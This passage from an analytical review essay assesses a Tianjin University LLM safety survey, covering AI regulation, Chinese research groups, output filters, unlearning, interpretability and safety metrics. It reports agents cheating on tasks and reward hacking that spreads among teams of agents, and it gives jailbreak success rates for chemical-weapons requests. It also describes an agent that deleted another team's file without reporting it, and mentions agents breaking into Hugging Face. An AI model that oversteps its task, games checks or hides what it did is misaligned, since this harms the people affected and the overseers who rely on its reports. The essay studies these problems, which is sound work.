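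The comparison also leaves out the Act's rules for general-purpose models. This omission matters far more than the error in the fine, because these rules apply most directly to the models the survey discusses. The adopted Act requires providers to document their general-purpose models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so a reader relying on early accounts of the Act could easily miss these rules.

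The survey's account of the United States was current at publication, but President Trump revoked the executive order four weeks later, on 20 January 2025. The order wasn't purely voluntary, since it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Shi and colleagues warned that without a federal law, rules could differ between states, as they now do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

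In 2024 a safety framework was a voluntary statement that a company could drop without legal consequences. SB 53 now requires large developers in California to publish one and follow it. The state can enforce this requirement, but it still has to find out what happens inside the company.

China gets the least detail of the three, which is surprising in a survey from a Chinese university. The comparison relies mainly on a 2023 report by CEIMIA, a research center in Montreal, and it names no Chinese law and gives no figure for the penalties. Elsewhere in the chapter, Shi and colleagues mention China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI but don't explain how the measures work. *The State of AI Safety in China* gives more detail. Companies have to put generative AI products through a security review and register them with the government, and at least 117 products had registered by March 2024.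 Under a national standard from February 2024, companies must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. The standard also mentions deception and self-replication as long-term risks but contains no concrete measures for them.

By late 2026 China still regulated AI through many separate measures. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The government has been stricter about particular products. A rule on AI companions bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors (*AI Safety in China*, "China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats"). Experts have been drafting versions of a general AI law since 2023, and the newsletter was still covering new drafts in October 2026.

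Much of the work on severe risks takes place in TC260, the standards body behind the 2024 standard. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, and in September it issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It also published a 90-page report on the risks of agents. Frameworks and reports don't bind companies the way a law does, but regulators can refer to them. Concordia AI expected the 2024 standard to guide the security reviews that companies already had to pass.

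### The Tianjin laboratory among Chinese research groups

The survey grew out of two earlier ones from the same laboratory. In 2023 Tianhao Shen led a survey of alignment methods, which are ways of making models act as people intend, and Zishan Guo led one on how to evaluate LLMs. Both also co-wrote the 2024 survey. Guo's survey covered ethics, bias, toxicity and truthfulness under alignment, and robustness and risky behavior such as seeking power under safety. Most of these topics reappear in the Tianjin taxonomy, but truthfulness no longer has its own heading, so the survey's biggest gap, ordinary false answers, is a topic the laboratory had previously covered.

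Between the surveys, the group built tests, mostly in Chinese, including CMoralEval, CRiskEval and a benchmark of social bias in Chinese. Another, OpenEval, tests models' capabilities and values and includes questions about self-awareness, power-seeking and cooperation with other AI systems. The group also studied whether training a model's values in one language carries over to others. Its experience with the problems of writing test questions helps explain the survey's strengths, while the chapters on companies and law summarize fields in which the group had published little. The TJUNLP Lab site doesn't list safety among Xiong's specialties.

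Concordia AI's 2024 report gives an idea of the laboratory's place in China. Concordia collected papers on the safety of the most capable models with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It found nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before. It also identified 11 key research groups. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three of these papers.

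Ten of the 11 groups belonged to Peking University, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance, so at most one could have been from Tianjin University. Concordia AI's report describes two papers from the Tianjin laboratory, OpenEval and the study of values across languages, so Concordia AI considered the laboratory's work relevant. The threshold favored large groups, and the count left out papers on smaller models, which many university laboratories use because they cost less to run.

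The field has grown a great deal since. In a July 2026 report cited in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. April's total is almost four times the monthly average of early 2024, but a single month may overstate the trend. The number of papers also doesn't measure whether models have become safer.

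Other Chinese groups have focused on different parts of the subject. At Peking University, Jiaming Ji led another broad survey of alignment in 2023, and Yaodong Yang's group has worked on using weaker models to correct stronger ones. Fudan researchers led *Safety at Scale* and built a test for the risks of models using tools. At Tsinghua, one group attacked models with altered images and tried to jailbreak teams of agents. The Tsinghua group's work is closer to computer security than most of what the Tianjin laboratory did before 2025.

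Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has more influence on policy than any of these university groups. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 report, describes it as a government-backed institution whose main purpose is to support the AI industry and make technical advances. Safety wasn't its stated focus, but it had already published SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harm and on cyberattacks. By 2026 it had co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's count. AI Safety in China reported that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the TC260 working group. The laboratory has perhaps the clearest route from research to national standards of any Chinese institution, but the survey leaves it out because all 11 research institutes on its list are foreign.

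There is little evidence of the survey's influence. Concordia AI's 2024 report came out before the survey, so it can't provide any. Citations alone would be weak evidence, since authors often cite a survey in their first paragraph only to show that a subject exists. A standard or company policy that adopted the survey's categories would be stronger evidence. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy refers to categories of unacceptable risk defined by outside researchers, but these come from a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI rather than from the survey.

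## The survey's proposed directions and how they have fared

*Large Language Model Safety* ends with less than three pages on five directions for future research: safer architectures, a filter between model and user, a way to delete unsafe information permanently, better tests, and international cooperation. None includes a design, so later work can strengthen or weaken the reasons for them but can't strictly prove them right or wrong.

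### Models with separate compartments

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that the survey describes as vulnerable to attack and prone to memorizing or leaking sensitive data. It adds that larger models leak more and are harder to control. It therefore proposes architectures with safety as a core principle, such as models that "inherently compartmentalize knowledge" or have built-in redundancy and ways to recover. It gives almost no other detail about them, and doesn't define a compartment or explain who would decide what goes into one and when the model could use it.

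The architecture may not be the main cause of these faults. A transformer memorizes a phone number because the number is in its training text and memorizing it improves prediction. Training any other network on the same text with the same objective would also encourage it to memorize the number. Harmful knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. A warning against mixing two cleaning products relies on the same chemistry as deliberately making the toxic gas, so a model without access to that chemistry couldn't give the warning.

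The nearest later attempt keeps the transformer and changes how it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reserve some of a model's parameters for one subject. Text labeled as belonging to that subject changes only those parameters, which they set to zero after training. When they removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as after a standard unlearning method. This suggests that compartments can work for a subject with fairly clear borders. Privacy would be much harder, because whether an address is private depends on whose it is and who is asking.

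### A filter between the model and the user

The second proposal is a safety control module that examines each answer before the user sees it. The survey cites Llama Guard as an early example. It also warns that such a module could filter too much, causing needless censorship and less creative answers.

A simple calculation supports the warning. Suppose a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share $t$ of the harmful requests and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that were harmless is then

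$$\frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h)+th}.$$

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but blocks 1% of harmless requests, about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* showed in tests that these mistakes can occur mainly in requests about certain subjects, such as health and law.

Newer filters can be much more precise. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters on examples that a model generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Refusals in real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the system needed 23.7% more computation to run.

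Safeguards still sometimes fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes jailbreak attacks that seek help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures measure all of a model's safeguards together, not the filter alone. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. After 50 attempts, that is about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account long before the fiftieth. But 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, says that protection gradually failed under sustained pressure.

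A filter on answers also misses harm that agents do through their actions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A toxicity filter would find nothing wrong with the agent's text. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured cheating with a broader monitor, an LLM that reviews an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

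When agents work in teams, blocking a bad result may not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing a task's automatic checks by cheating. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents cheated. A control module for agents would therefore also need to hide rejected work from the other agents.

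### Removing unsafe information for good

The survey's most ambitious proposal is a "universal, unified mechanism" that would permanently eliminate unsafe information. It argues that present methods either hide such information or remove it one item at a time. Its main evidence is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2's internals before and after training it to be less toxic.

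The version they used, GPT-2 medium, has 24 layers, and part of each layer contains 4,096 small components. If $x$ is the model's internal state when it reaches such a layer, the components together add

$$\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

to that state. The key $k_i$ controls how strongly component $i$ responds, and the value $v_i$ is what it contributes. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and grows with positive ones. A component therefore does very little unless the state points in roughly the same direction as its key.

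Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal state, and it was right 94% of the time on comments held back from training. The classifier amounts to a direction in the model's internal space, so they could look for values that pointed the same way. They collected 128, and the ones they list mostly made insults and obscenities more likely. To check whether these values helped cause toxic output, they subtracted one of them from the state in the last layer. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

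They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They had prepared 24,576 pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation, but training stopped improving after about 6,000. The toxicity score was then 0.208, but the weights had barely changed and the toxic components were still there.

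DPO had changed the state that reached the toxic components. Tiny adjustments across the earlier layers added up to a shift $\delta$, so a toxic component now received $(x+\delta)\cdot k_i$, which was often too low to activate it. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic components by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had just after the training.

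The experiment used a small model from 2019, a single behavior and an automatic toxicity scorer. Undoing the training this way requires access to the weights, which a user with only a chat window doesn't have, but the findings are also a plausible explanation for why jailbreaks work. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and discourages large departures from it. By design, the method preserves what the model learned earlier, including, in this case, how to produce abusive text.

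Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular information from a trained model. The survey cites two 2024 studies, by Łucki and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues, as evidence that "unlearned" models can still reveal private data and that further training on a few examples can restore the information that was supposed to be gone. A few examples can't contain everything the model was supposed to forget, so much of it must have stayed in the weights.

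Whether permanent removal is possible depends on the standard. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget a set of documents $F$ from its training data $D$. The strictest standard is that the result should be equivalent to a model trained on $D\setminus F$, the data without those documents. Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition, but is far too expensive to do for every deletion request. Filtering the data before the first training run costs far less, but the developer has to know in advance what to leave out.

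O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried such filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data stripped of text related to biological threats. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training could, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence that something close to removal is achievable. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might look it up.

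A single mechanism for removing all unsafe information is much less plausible. Developers can't delete toxicity the way they might delete a fact, and a model that couldn't recognize insults would be bad at moderating a forum. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used security skills that defenders also need, so deleting those skills would have removed the danger but also the ability to help defenders.

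### Looking inside the model

*Large Language Model Safety* proposes that researchers use what interpretability reveals about a model's internals to audit its safety and to reduce invented answers, privacy leaks, toxicity and bias. It warns that the same knowledge could help attackers and that people might trust explanations too much. Lee and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 support both the proposal and the warning about attackers, since the same components can be used to find where to suppress toxicity and where to restore it.

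The survey describes deep learning models as "black boxes" that even their developers may not fully understand. Recent findings are more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons (the small components in each layer) in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He was disputing the usual view that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2026 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

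Readable neurons should make it easier to find components like the toxic ones in GPT-2, but they don't guarantee that an auditor can understand a whole behavior by inspecting them. GPT-2's safety training made small changes across the network, so someone who inspected only the toxic components would have found them intact and might have concluded that the training had no effect.

### One score for safety

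According to the survey, most metrics fit only one benchmark or task, which gives a fragmented picture. It proposes a unified metric or framework that covers many situations and kinds of model. A common framework would help people who now have to compare attack success rates from different judges. A single number is riskier because it may measure something other than safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Safetywashing*. They collected models' scores on capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched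 their ranking by capability score.

Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an LLM grades answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues point out that a company can therefore improve its "alignment" score just by training a larger model, though this is arguably no surprise, since both tests could be seen as measures of helpfulness all along. They claim that a high correlation makes a benchmark poor evidence of separate progress on safety, but not that a low one makes it good.

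Averaging can make this worse. Suppose each of $n$ safety tests, scaled to have a variance of 1, has the same correlation $r$ with capability, and what remains of each score is independent of the others. The correlation between their average and capability is then

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}.$$

With $r=0.5$ and sixteen tests, the average's correlation with capability is about 0.92. Even if each test measured something distinct about safety, the average would mostly measure how capable the model is. Real tests wouldn't fit these assumptions exactly, and scores on some fall as models improve, which would lower the correlation. Even so, anyone who proposes a unified score should report how it correlates with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for every safety benchmark.

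A narrow test can be more informative. In December 2026, Gray Swan published how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
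| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and a single grade for the company would hide that spread. Models also rank differently from one risk to another. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, 东方财富网 reports that attacks succeeded least often against two Gemini 4 models (2.3% and 2.5%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%). This ranking should probably matter more than the one for cheating to a company whose agents read email from strangers, and an average of the two would be a poor guide for it.

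The cheating rates also have weaknesses. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Cheating is also hard to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and LLM judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one. This makes the count more dependable, but presumably misses any shortcut the testers didn't plant.

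An agent's low cheating rate when working alone may also be a poor predictor of its behavior in a team. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of them did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. These results are especially relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, where hundreds of agents shared their methods.

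### International cooperation

The last direction is international cooperation, with rules that work across borders and research communities that include law and ethics as well as computer science. The survey gives the details in its governance chapter. It argues that national rules can't deal with problems such as misinformation and flows of personal data between countries, and it proposes a "flexible, multi-tiered framework" that combines binding agreements with voluntary standards. The framework has five components:

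- a shared taxonomy of AI risks;
- international standards, perhaps under the United Nations or the World Trade Organization, with a global council to oversee compliance;
- agreements on privacy and on sharing data, with the EU's data protection law as a template;
- common principles of ethics and human rights;
- treaties that balance countries' control over their own technology with cooperation on security, including export controls on AI with military uses.

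The survey acknowledges the main objection, that competition between the United States and China could prevent such an arrangement, but it never explains why either country would accept one. Export controls could make agreement harder, because rivals also use them against each other. The survey criticizes existing international forums for lacking means of enforcement, but the council it proposes would rely on voluntary reporting and peer review. The unfulfilled pledges from the Seoul summit suggest that these would achieve little.

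The first component has made the most visible progress. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The malfunctions include unreliable answers, which are the biggest omission from the Tianjin survey's taxonomy. The survey offers its own taxonomy as a model for the global one, but says the global one should sort risks by level, which its own doesn't do. Bengio's report is the better starting point, though it describes evidence and doesn't recommend policies.

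Standards for particular tests may be easier to agree on than treaties. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, which an agent could do without breaking any stated rule. Until testers settle on one definition, cheating rates from UK AISI and Gray Swan won't be comparable, even for the same model.
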